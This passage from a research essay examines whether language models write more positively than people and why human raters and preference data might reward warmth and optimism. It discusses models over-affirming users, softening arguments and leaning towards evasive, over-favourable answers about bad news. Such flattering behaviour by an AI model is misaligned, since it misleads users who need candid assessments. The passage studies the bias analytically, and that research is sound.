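Reddit gives a less polite baseline. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), human judges mistook model-written Reddit conversations for real ones 39 per cent of the time. Llama 3 70B was more convincing than GPT-4o, but the models had trouble with emotionally charged and polarised discussion. In *How AI and Humans Express Comfort Differently*, Hu and Zhang compared Reddit users with ChatGPT on eight counselling themes, using hand annotation as well as software. ChatGPT mostly gave positive evaluations that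 affirmed what people had done. Reddit users evaluated less often but in more varied ways, and frequently passed negative moral judgement.

That study comes closer than the others to measuring how favourably models judge the user. But strangers on Reddit are a harsh baseline for an assistant, as forum users were for the candle-shop question. Comparing ChatGPT's replies with counsellors' replies to the same messages would show whether ChatGPT is too affirming for the role it is playing.

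### Personas from Bangladesh

In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) wrote 100 questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh and put them to people and to seven models, including GPT-5. The models played eight characters, such as a supporter of one of the two main parties, a woman or a Hindu, and the human answers for each character came from members of that group. On the 1 to 9 word-happiness scale, the models' answers averaged 5.99 and the human answers 5.60.

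The gap of 0.39 is not comparable to the 0.10 gap between tweets from parks and other tweets, because Prama and colleagues left out all words with scores between 4 and 6, which widens the differences. If neutral words with a score of 5 made up half of each text, putting them back would halve the gap.

The individual words are more revealing. The models used "freedom", "harmony", "rights" and "support" more than the respondents did, and "violence", "corruption", "attacks" and "failure" less. They also used "liberation" more, but many of the questions concern the Liberation War of 1971, so that word may be part of a name rather than a sign of mood. Most of the other words suggest a real difference in content. Asked who declared independence, a human supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party accused the rival Awami League of deliberately distorting history. GPT-5, in the same role, replied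 that the title "Father of the Nation" should not be "monopolized".

Here GPT-5 gives a milder opinion than the supporter's, rather than the same opinion in more pleasant words. Human annotators noticed such failures. They accepted about 87 per cent of the human answers as full answers, but only 62 per cent of those from GPT-5, the best of the seven models. The higher word score therefore partly reflects poor role-playing on bitter subjects, and it can't be applied directly to a chatbot speaking for itself.

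A larger and newer comparison finds the same lean in survey answers, where wording is not a factor. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had 18 models simulate respondents to large surveys, including the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. The models leaned only moderately towards benevolent answers. Turning on their reasoning reduced the lean but did not remove it, which is consistent with the reasoning models' lower scores in the chat study.

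### Essays that models revise

Comparing edits allows an even closer match, because the person and the model start from the same essay. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and used the NRC list to compare the models' revisions with the students'.

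When given a general instruction to improve the essay, the models mainly added emotional language, both positive and negative, with a modest shift towards the positive. They raised the density of positive words by 37 to 54 per cent and of negative words by 24 to 38 per cent, while the students' revisions typically changed any category by less than 5 per cent. At the midpoints of the models' ranges, a draft with 6 positive and 3 negative words in every 100 would have about 8.7 positive and 3.9 negative after revision, so the ratio of positive to negative would rise only from 2.0 to 2.2.

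Some of the increase may be a side effect of denser prose. The models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and determiners, such as "the" and "this", by 25 to 50 per cent. Deleting 10 such words from every 100, with no other change, would raise the density of all the remaining words, positive and negative, by 11 per cent.

A change in the argument is more worrying than a change in vocabulary. One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, instructed to correct only the grammar, turned this objection into a matter of timing by writing that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and "truly reap their advantages". But models don't always make arguments more favourable. Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write on whether money leads to happiness, some of them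 with access to GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took neither side was 69 per cent higher among people who relied on it heavily than among people without it.

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) report the contrary result. They had several older open models improve argumentative texts, including the self-driving essays. With their main model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, average polarity fell slightly, from 0.132 to 0.114 on a scale from −1 to 1. About 46 per cent of the texts became clearly more negative and 27 per cent clearly more positive. They conclude that the model moves texts towards a neutral tone.

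Their figures also show how percentages can mislead. The average change in polarity was +629 per cent, while the median was −15 per cent. Some of the human texts scored close to zero, so a tiny absolute change became a very large relative one. Reporting only the average would give the impression that positivity had risen more than sevenfold, when the texts had on the whole become less positive.

The two findings may conflict less than they appear to. Positive and negative words cancel out in a polarity score, so an essay that gains both kinds can keep nearly the same score. Abdulhai and colleagues counted the two kinds separately. The models and instructions also differed. Settling the question would require applying both measures to the same revisions.

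Abdulhai and colleagues also compared verdicts, using about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They selected papers for which detection software classified one review as written by a person and one as written by a model. The model-written reviews gave scores one point higher on average. Both reviews were of the same paper, so differences in paper quality can't explain the gap. Differences between the reviewers might, because people who hand their reviewing to a chatbot may be lenient or hurried, and they may also have chosen the score themselves.

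### Other languages

Results in languages other than English are scarce and hard to compare. Huber and Niklaus also tested very short German arguments, which the models made much more positive, while they made the English texts more negative. This doesn't show that models write more positively in German, because the German texts went through a different classifier, which gave the originals an average probability of only 4 per cent for "positive". A rise to 8 per cent would double the score but leave the typical text neutral. The short texts also grew by about 40 per cent, whereas the longer English essays shrank.

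Sentiment classifiers can be biased in ways that differ by language. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) tested them on product reviews. Language models undercounted positive French reviews by 5 to 8 percentage points but had no such bias in Japanese. A smaller classifier, mDeBERTa, was balanced in French but missed negative reviews in Japanese. As with generous word ratings, errors common to human and model text largely cancel out when the two are compared within one language, but not when the gap in French is compared with the gap in Japanese.

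*OptimismBench* (2026) measured optimism in models' forecasts rather than in their tone. It found Gemini Flash too optimistic in all six languages it tested. In its main tests, GPT-5.4 leaned towards optimism and Claude Sonnet 4.6 towards pessimism.

### Happy endings, then and now

One of the best-known early results comes from a study of fiction. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 819 film synopses from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each from its title, genre and opening situation. People with training in English or story analysis then sorted 440 of the synopses by how the main character's fortunes changed over the story.

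| Shape of the story | Human | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall ("Riches to Rags") | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, fall ("Oedipus") | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Steady rise ("Rags to Riches") | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The two unhappy shapes make up 23.9 per cent of the human synopses and 3.0 per cent of GPT-4's. Tian and colleagues also had GPT-4 choose three adjectives for the main character's feelings in each sentence, and looked up how pleasant those adjectives are. GPT-4's characters felt better than the human writers' characters, especially in the second half of the stories. GPT-4 may describe feelings too cheerfully, but it described both sets of stories, so this bias alone would not necessarily create the gap.

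More than half of GPT-4's synopses followed the pattern most common in the human synopses, in which the hero gets into trouble and then out of it. A model that nearly always picks the most popular plot will look optimistic whenever that plot ends well, even if the model has no bias towards happiness. This can't be the whole explanation, because the steady rise is rare in the human synopses and GPT-4 used it three times as often as people did.

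The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) still relies on the GPT-4 study for its claim that model-written stories are uniformly positive. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) object to the fixed list of shapes and to using condensed summaries instead of the stories themselves. Their own study of ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, confirms that models' stories resemble each other more than people's do, but it doesn't measure how happy the stories are.

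The best evidence on newer models is from Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*. They took 10,272 published short stories, reconstructed a writing prompt for each, and had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each write a version several thousand words long. Gemini 3 Flash then answered 304 questions about every story. This meant it was judging its own stories too, which is not ideal, but its answers agreed well with human readers' on a sample of 240 (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

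The resolution comes through inner understanding or acceptance in 47 per cent of the models' stories, against 27 per cent of the human ones. The main character's choices decide the outcome more often in the models' stories (69 against 46 per cent) and are less often morally ambiguous (38 against 59 per cent). Yet the judge tagged the settings of 88 per cent of Gemini's stories as bleak and oppressive, the highest share of any source, and GPT-5.4 tends to leave reconciliations unresolved. A story in which a widow comes to terms with her husband's death ends in acceptance, but few readers would call the ending happy. Newer models clearly write tidier stories than people do, with the lesson spelled out. Russell and colleagues' categories don't include a count of unhappy endings, so we can't tell from them whether newer models still avoid such endings as GPT-4 did.

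## What the psychology of rating predicts about human raters

Several of the comparisons so far found models more approving than people, and one obvious possible cause is the people who rate the models' answers. Raters are often generous, but generosity alone can't explain the gap, because preference tuning mostly uses comparisons between two answers, and a rater who is equally generous to both favours neither. Raters push a model towards positivity only if they like an answer better for being positive. The best psychological evidence that people have this preference comes from cancer patients judging their doctors.

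### Generous ratings

Leniency is a rater's habit of scoring everything higher than it deserves. Online star ratings are a familiar example. Georgios Zervas, Davide Proserpio and John Byers found in 2015 that nearly 95 per cent of properties on Airbnb, the holiday-rental site, averaged 4.5 or 5 stars. Some of those averages may be deserved, since bad properties tend to disappear. But hosts and guests also review each other, which makes a harsh review awkward, and disappointed guests may not leave a review.

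People rate other people especially favourably. The psychologist David Sears proposed in 1983 that the more something resembles an individual person, the more favourably we rate it. For example, a particular politician tends to get better ratings than politicians as a group. A chatbot that writes in the first person might get better ratings for the same reason.

The halo effect is the tendency for a good impression of one quality to improve people's judgements of others. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men on separate qualities, such as physique and intelligence, agreed too closely to be independent judgements. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, students watched the same lecturer behave either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the warm version also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent more highly. A rater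 who likes the tone of an answer might likewise rate it as accurate without checking.

### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose a rater's private score for an answer has three parts:

score = merit + leniency + bonus for positivity

In this example, the neutral and warm answers about the candle shop from the first section both have a merit of 2.0, since they contain the same judgement. The table shows four raters. Lenient raters add 3.0 to every answer's score, and raters who like warmth add 0.5 to the warm answer's score. The last column shows the result of applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between the two scores.

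| Rater | Neutral answer | Warm answer | Difference | Chance of choosing the warm answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, indifferent to tone | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 50% |
| Lenient, indifferent to tone | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 50% |
| Strict, likes warmth | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Lenient, likes warmth | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 62% |

Lenient raters give every response a higher score, but their leniency doesn't change which of two responses they choose. A reward model trained on comparisons would therefore learn nothing from that leniency, even if very lenient people made a million of them.

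The halo effect raises only the warm answer's score, so it does not cancel out when a rater compares two answers. The tendency that Sears described does cancel out if both answers seem equally human, because the rater is then equally generous to both. But if the warm answer seems more like a person talking, the rater scores it higher for that reason too.

Leniency can still distort the data when developers collect scores and convert them into comparisons. On a five-star scale, a lenient rater who would score two answers 5.0 and 5.5 has to give both five stars, so a preference for the warmer one is lost. If a strict rater scores one answer and a lenient rater scores the other, the second answer may win only because its rater was lenient. This mismatch adds noise but not bias if developers assign answers to raters at random.

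Even a real bonus for warmth has less effect on raters' choices when the answers differ in merit. If the warm answer is also better by 2.0 points, raters choose it 88% of the time without the bonus and 92% with it. When the answers are equally good, the same bonus raises the figure from 50% to 62%. A preference for warmth should therefore show up most clearly between answers of similar merit, and modern models often produce answers that are hard to separate on merit.

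### Thumbs up, thumbs down

Many chatbots also let users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a single answer. The user isn't comparing two answers, so the rating also reflects how lenient that user is. Suppose lenient users approve of 90 per cent of answers and strict users approve of 50 per cent, whatever the tone. Lenient users may also write friendlier messages, to which the model replies more warmly. If 80 per cent of the warm answers go to lenient users, but only 20 per cent of the neutral ones do, the warm answers get 82 per cent approval and the neutral ones 58 per cent. A developer who pools all the clicks would conclude that users like warmth, even though tone affected nobody's rating. Comparing answers given to the same kind of user would remove the difference.

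Ratings can also favour warm answers because users choose whether to click at all. Suppose 1,000 people receive the neutral answer, 1,000 receive the warm one, and 700 in each group are satisfied. If 5 per cent of the satisfied users click thumbs-up, each answer gets 35 such clicks. Of the 300 dissatisfied users in each group, 10 per cent click thumbs-down on the neutral answer but only 5 per cent do so on the warm one, because complaining about a kind reply feels rude. Thumbs-up then make up 54 per cent of the clicks on the neutral answer (35 of 65) and 70 per cent of those on the warm one (35 of 50). Paid annotators who have to judge every pair they receive can't abstain in this way.

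### The more optimistic doctor

The most direct evidence that people prefer a positive message comes from a randomised trial in Houston. In *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015) showed 100 patients with advanced cancer two videos of about four minutes each. In both, an actor playing a doctor talked to a patient who had already had several lines of chemotherapy and was not a good candidate for more. One doctor explained that no further treatment options remained. The other added vague remarks about possible future treatments, such as if the patient grew stronger. Both doctors made five empathetic statements and used the same body language, and each actor played both doctors in different versions of the videos.

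The patients thought the more optimistic doctor was more compassionate. On a scale from 0 (best) to 50 (worst), the median score was 15 for the more optimistic message and 23 for the less optimistic one. When asked which doctor they preferred, 57 patients chose the more optimistic one, 22 chose the less optimistic one, and 21 had no preference. Of those with a preference, 72 per cent chose the more optimistic doctor. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a score gap of about 0.95, nearly twice the bonus in the table.

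The result also looks like a halo effect. 63 patients rated the doctor trustworthy after the optimistic message, compared with 39 after the realistic one. 73 rated the doctor capable after the optimistic message, compared with 50 after the realistic one, although the optimistic doctor had shown no more skill. Yet before seeing the videos, the patients had not expressed a significant preference for optimistic over realistic messages (p = 0.06). People's stated preferences may therefore be a poor guide to which adviser they will choose.

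The order of the videos mattered about as much as the message. The doctor shown second got a median score of 14, against 23 for the doctor shown first. Tanco and colleagues randomised the order, so it can't explain the preference for optimism, but it shows how easily an irrelevant factor can change this kind of judgement. Anyone who collects comparisons of chatbot answers should randomise their order too.

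Because the trial held empathy constant and varied the prospects, it is evidence that patients prefer hopeful content, meaning optimistic statements of fact in the first section's terms. It didn't test whether they would prefer a warmer wording of the same bleak prognosis.

A larger study suggests how such a preference might do harm. In *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread. Chemotherapy can prolong life in such cases but doesn't cure the cancer. Yet 69 per cent of the lung patients and 81 per cent of the colorectal patients did not say that a cure was "not at all likely". Patients who gave their doctors the highest ratings for communication were the most likely to be mistaken about this.

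| Score for the doctors' communication (0–100) | Mistaken, lung cancer | Mistaken, colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 61% | 72% |
| 80 to 99 | 69% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 85% |

After adjusting for other factors, Weeks and colleagues put the odds ratio between the top and bottom groups at 1.90 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.33 to 2.72). Because the outcome was common, the risk rose proportionally less than this near doubling of the odds. The table shows a rise of 13 percentage points for each cancer.

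Weeks and colleagues infer that patients see doctors as better communicators when those doctors are more optimistic about chemotherapy. But nobody recorded what the doctors said, so the data allow other explanations. One is leniency, since a person who is positive about everything would rate both the doctor and the chemotherapy's chances highly, without either answer affecting the other. Weinfurt, Kim and Meropol pointed out another in a published reply: patients may answer such questions to express a positive attitude, not to estimate their prognosis. The Houston trial avoids both problems because the same patients judged both doctors, in random order. Although the trial is smaller, it provides much stronger evidence.

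### Blaming the messenger

People also dislike those who bring them bad news, even when the messenger had no part in it. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on this. In one, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won two dollars, and a colleague read it out (described in Warren, 2019, *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality*). Participants who lost found the colleague less likeable than winners did. In another, people imagined hearing the result of a skin biopsy from one nurse while a second nurse waited to book the next appointment. When the result was bad, only the nurse who delivered it became less likeable.

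When a rater compares two answers that both tell the user the candle shop will probably fail, the rater's dislike of the messenger applies to both and cancels out, just as leniency does. The dislike affects the choice only when one answer delivers the bad news and the other avoids it. This predicts that raters will lean towards the evasive or over-favourable answer, which is a more worrying bias than a taste for friendly wording.

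Wording may still help by making the messenger seem well-meaning. In one experiment, people bet 50 cents on whether a newspaper headline would have an odd or even number of words. Those who lost suspected that the researcher who told them the result had hoped they would lose. John and colleagues found that people disliked the bearer of bad news less when they knew that person meant well. A sentence of sympathy before the verdict on the shop might have the same effect. If so, raters would prefer the warm answer to the neutral one even though both deliver the same news.

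### Keeping bad news back

People are reluctant to give bad news, which psychologists call the MUM effect (from "keeping mum about undesirable messages"). The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes the original experiment, run by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser in 1970. Participants who thought they were comparing deodorants overheard that a man named Glenn Lester should phone home about some very good or very bad news. When he walked in, nine participants in the good-news group told him everything at once, but only two in the bad-news group did. The others tended to tell him to call home without saying what kind of news it was.

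In Dibble's *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (2008), people who passed on test scores in person questioned whether the test was valid only when the score was low. This finding applies to the people who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning rather than to raters, because the writers have to break bad news, at least in imagination, while raters only compare finished answers. A habit of softening could therefore enter the model before any preference tuning. An example answer that casts doubt on unwelcome evidence would teach the model to do the same.

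It is unclear how strongly this affects a writer who never meets the user. The Decision Lab also describes an experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson, in which people delivered bad test results more slowly than good ones if they thought the test-taker could see them, but equally fast if they thought they were unseen. That suggests they were hesitating for show, which an anonymous annotator has no reason to do. But in *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017), students imagined knowing whether a close friend had passed an exam, and their reluctance to share the result averaged 5.44 for a fail and 2.27 for a pass on a scale from 1 to 7. It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame did.

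People are apparently somewhat reluctant to pass on bad news even to strangers, though a friend's feelings matter more to them. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if by accident. Finders sent on more of the postcards that had good news for the addressee, whom they had never met, than of those that had bad news. This happened only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

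### When criticism wins

Other findings suggest a preference for criticism. Teresa Amabile gave 55 students two excerpts from book reviews by the same critic, each in a positive and a negative version, without telling them who wrote the reviews. According to The Dish (2014), the students thought the negative reviewer much more intelligent but less warm, and most thought that reviewer more competent. They also liked negative reviewers less, according to the abstract of Amabile's paper, quoted in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*.

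The Houston patients, by contrast, thought the more optimistic doctor was more able, and Warren reports that in one of the messenger experiments people judged the bearer of bad news less competent. One difference is who the criticism or bad news affects. A harsh book review does the reader no harm and may suggest high standards, but bad news from a doctor hurts the person hearing it, or a patient much like them. If this explains the conflict, raters should accept or even reward severity towards other people's work but dislike it towards their own. The wording of the question would also matter, since raters might favour the critic when asked "Which answer is more expert?" and the encourager when asked "Which would you rather receive?"

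People facing bad news don't necessarily want it cushioned, either. Newman (2013) reports that in research by Angela Legg and Kate Sweeny, more than 75 per cent of people due to get both good and bad news wanted the bad news first. This suggests that some raters would rather see "I wouldn't sign the lease" at the top of the answer than after two sentences of sympathy, though a preference about order doesn't show that people wanted harsher news. People's preference also depended on whether they would use the news to change their behaviour, and someone who has to decide about a lease tomorrow has more use for the verdict than someone waiting for an exam result.

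*Poisoned Praise* describes how powerful people discount compliments from subordinates and can come to think less of the people who give them. An annotator choosing between answers is in a somewhat similar position. Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) also find a negativity bias in the impressions people form of each other. If it also applies to answers, one obvious mistake could lower a warm answer's rating more than its warmth raises it.

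### Annotators who have no settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often don't know what they like, unlike the raters in the examples so far. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Survey researchers have found for decades that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

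Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two AI datasets of scores from 0 to 100, using cases where one annotator had rated much the same thing twice. In PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent). In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, they differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs (35.7 per cent). The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of their own pairs, far above the overall rate, presumably because the annotators with the most pairs were unusually consistent.

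One annotator scored the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to imagine a preference that would explain those scores. Ghafouri and colleagues selected 44 cases in which an annotator had given different scores to an identical exchange. They classified 25 (57 per cent) as showing no real preference and 14 (32 per cent) as judgements formed on the spot. These percentages apply only to inconsistent ratings, not to all annotations.

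The paper also argues that inconsistent annotators' ratings are skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Unreliable raters may be lenient, but random answering could produce the same pattern. If careful annotators average 75 on a set of mostly harmful prompts, careless ones who click anywhere on the scale will average about 50 without being lenient. An annotator who gives every prompt 100, meanwhile, is perfectly consistent and has the highest possible average.

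The effect on positivity depends on which kind of unsettled judgement is common. Random choices only weaken a preference. If raters who like warmth choose the warm answer 62 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent of their choices become coin flips, the figure drops to about 58 per cent. Judgements formed on the spot could instead strengthen the preference. A rater who has no view on whether the candle shop would survive still has to pick an answer, and may go by tone because it is easy to notice.

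Raters may also interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. The second annotator would reliably choose warm answers, so no consistency test would reveal the difference in interpretation. Clearer instructions might change those choices, but they would have less effect on raters who simply like pleasant answers.

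All these figures come from scores, and comparisons may be more consistent. An annotator who feels generous on Monday and strict on Friday will give the same answer different scores, but if they compare two answers on the same day, their mood affects both equally. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

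### From patients to paid annotators

The researchers told the Houston patients that the messages had nothing to do with their own illness, so the patients were judging how a doctor spoke to someone else, much as many annotators judge answers to other people's questions. But the patients all had advanced cancer, and the hopeful message probably affected their own hopes. An annotator reading about a stranger's candle shop doesn't have their own savings at stake, so good news should appeal to them less. They should also feel less need for candour, because they don't have to act on the advice.

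Paid annotators also work under instructions, which may tell them to put accuracy first, and developers can check their work, whereas the patients only said which doctor they preferred. Good instructions could reduce the effect of optimism on annotators' choices, at least where annotators can check the facts. Where they can't, a halo effect could lead them to give an answer a high mark for accuracy because its tone is pleasant, and they would believe they had followed the instructions.

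The messenger experiments are harder to apply to people rating a chatbot. Participants disliked the messenger partly because they suspected that the messenger wanted the bad outcome, and people may not suspect a chatbot of that. Users rating their own conversations are closer to the patients and the losers of the two-dollar draw, because the news is about them. Users' thumbs-up clicks should therefore favor optimistic answers more than paid annotators' comparisons do, and annotators who ask about their own lives should favor them more than annotators who judge a stranger's question. Apart from the finding about good motives, there is little psychological evidence about how raters choose between two wordings of the same bad news, so the size of that preference has to be measured from preference data.

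## Testing preference data for a preference for positive answers

The simplest way to test a preference dataset is to label the tone of each answer and count how often raters preferred the more positive one. The count alone is weak evidence that they prefer a positive tone, since they may have chosen the positive answer because it was longer, more accurate or closer to what the user asked for. A tester can adjust for these differences statistically, but a better method is to show raters the same answer written in two tones.

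### Which tones win on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Arena, the organisation behind it, published an analysis of tone in these votes. It had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, sort the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Arena instructed Gemini to judge only the chatbot's manner, regardless of how cheerful or gloomy the subject was. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic and encouraging, while "negative" covered answers that were slightly dismissive, mildly critical or frustrated. The labels therefore measure something close to warm tone, mixed with some praise, not optimism about facts.

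The last column of the table gives the difference in score for each win rate p, calculated from the Bradley-Terry formula as ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Pairing | Share won by the first tone | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive against negative | 78% | 1.27 |
| Very negative against negative | 65% | 0.62 |
| Very positive against neutral | 64% | 0.58 |
| Very negative against neutral | 54% | 0.16 |

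If each tone had one fixed score, the gap between any two tones would equal the difference between their gaps to a third. Neutral answers trail very positive ones by 0.58 and negative answers trail them by 1.27, so neutral should lead negative by 0.69, a win rate of 67 per cent. Using very negative answers as the point of comparison instead gives a lead of 0.46, or 61 per cent. The two results are close enough to treat tone as a single scale. Very positive answers rank first on it, followed by very negative, neutral and negative ones, so the scale doesn't run from gloomy to cheerful.

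Arena attributes the success of very negative answers to requests such as "Roast me" or "Make fun of me". A model that declines to insult such a user, or does it blandly, has failed at the task. The 54 per cent is therefore poor evidence that people like hostility. Similarly, some of the 64 per cent for very positive answers may come from people who asked for a birthday toast or a pep talk, where a neutral tone would be a flaw. Because Gemini had to disregard the users' messages, its labels don't show whether the user requested the tone.

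### Holding length and formatting constant

The win rates in the table take account of tone and nothing else. To adjust for other features, Arena built on a method from Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, who added style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here σ is the logistic function, and s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models that wrote the answers. Each z is a difference in style between the answers, and its γ is the weight estimated from the voters' choices. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the two answers' combined total, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, but answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. Li and colleagues found that length had a far larger weight than headers, lists or bold type. A test of tone that leaves out length will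 therefore attribute to tone votes that were due to length.

When Arena added tone and the number of emojis to the formula, several models changed rank. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose. These changes reflect the controls for formatting and emojis as well as tone, so they don't isolate the effect of tone. Arena also reports that positive tone kept a strong effect "even without formatting", but that test dropped the formatting features from the regression, so the estimated effect of tone could include some of the effect of formatting.

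*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analyses the same platform more strictly, using 85,257 votes from 2024 and 2025. A language model labelled each answer positive, neutral or negative. The regression then controlled for length, layout, emojis, reading difficulty, hedging and which model wrote the answer. Without this last control, a strong model that happened to write positive answers would make positivity look like a reason for winning.

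| Comparison | Same tastes for every request and user | Tastes vary by request and user |
|---|---|---|
| Positive against neutral | 0.177 (54% wins) | 0.054 (51% wins) |
| Negative against neutral | −0.016 (50% wins) | −0.337 (42% wins) |

The win rates in brackets were calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula. When Caoui let tastes vary only between users, the figure for positive answers stayed at 0.190, so the fall to 0.054 comes from letting tastes vary with the request. This is probably because models write positive answers mostly where positivity is welcome, so an average over those conversations overstates its appeal elsewhere. The negative row fits Arena's account of "Roast me". Only 1 or 2 per cent of answers are negative, and many of them may respond to users who wanted a negative answer. Once the regression accounts for that, answers lose many votes for a negative tone.

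The average effect of a positive tone ranges from about −0.10 to 0.18 across topics. For coding it is small or slightly negative, presumably because encouragement is of little use to someone whose program won't run. Users differ even more than topics do. Caoui estimates that the taste for positivity has a standard deviation of 0.43 between users, around an average of 0.054. If tastes are normally distributed, as the regression assumes, then for a typical request about 55 per cent of users prefer the positive answer and 45 per cent prefer the neutral one.

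These estimates may be too low for some purposes, because the controls remove part of what people mean by a cheerful answer. Emojis have a separate weight of 0.135 in the simpler regression, so an answer with both a positive tone and an emoji would win about 58 per cent of the time against one with neither. A sympathetic opening also makes an answer longer, and longer answers win more votes regardless of tone. The estimates could equally be too high, because controlling for a model's identity adjusts only for its average quality. If a model is both more upbeat and more accurate on questions that are easy for it, its accuracy on those questions will still make its tone look more persuasive than it is.

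### PRISM, UltraFeedback and hh-rlhf

Other datasets give less consistent results, partly because researchers have compared the answers in different ways. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* compared the sentiment of preferred and dispreferred answers in PRISM and in UltraFeedback, a large dataset in which GPT-4, not people, scored the answers. Preferred answers were more positive in both (p < 0.001), and the gap was larger in PRISM. The UltraFeedback result is evidence of which answers GPT-4 scores highly, so it is relevant to models that developers tune with such data, but it can't show what human raters like.

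The PRISM comparison has a different weakness, which is that its preferred and dispreferred answers may respond to different questions. It includes 97,108 preferred answers and only 39,634 dispreferred ones. Matched pairs would give equal numbers of each, so the researchers seem to have divided the answers by the raters' scores. If answers about holidays tend to score well and answers about abortion tend to score badly, the preferred group will be more cheerful even if no rater ever preferred a cheerful answer to a neutral one on the same question. Differences in leniency between raters don't cancel out here either, and the study's VADER scores depend partly on the length of the answer.

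Tone hardly seems to matter in Anthropic's hh-rlhf data, which contain about 160,000 training pairs of answers judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.017 between an answer's sentiment and whether raters chose it, and −0.007 for politeness markers. Chosen answers show slightly more joy and love, and rejected ones slightly more anger, but the distributions are almost the same.

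However, the comparison may have hidden a real preference. The texts average about 950 characters, and the sample rows contain whole conversations in which only the last reply differs. This suggests that Oprea and Bâra scored whole conversations, in which case most of the text in each pair is identical. Suppose half of all texts count as positive, and the two texts in a pair have different labels in only one pair in ten. A correlation of 0.017 would then mean that the positive text was preferred in about 58 per cent of the pairs with different labels. Scoring only the final replies would show whether there is such a preference.

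One of their sample pairs also shows why raters may pass over the more cheerful reply. A user writes that they feel much better when they get drunk. The rejected reply begins "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake", while the chosen one suggests deep breaths or mindfulness. A rater could dislike the cheerful reply because it approves of heavy drinking, not because of its tone.

### Comparing the two answers directly

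Instead of scoring each answer separately, a tester can have a model read both answers to a request and pick the friendlier one. This keeps the request the same and leaves out pairs that don't differ in friendliness. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, did this for 40 traits, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. They summarise each trait in a strength score:

strength = κ × relevance

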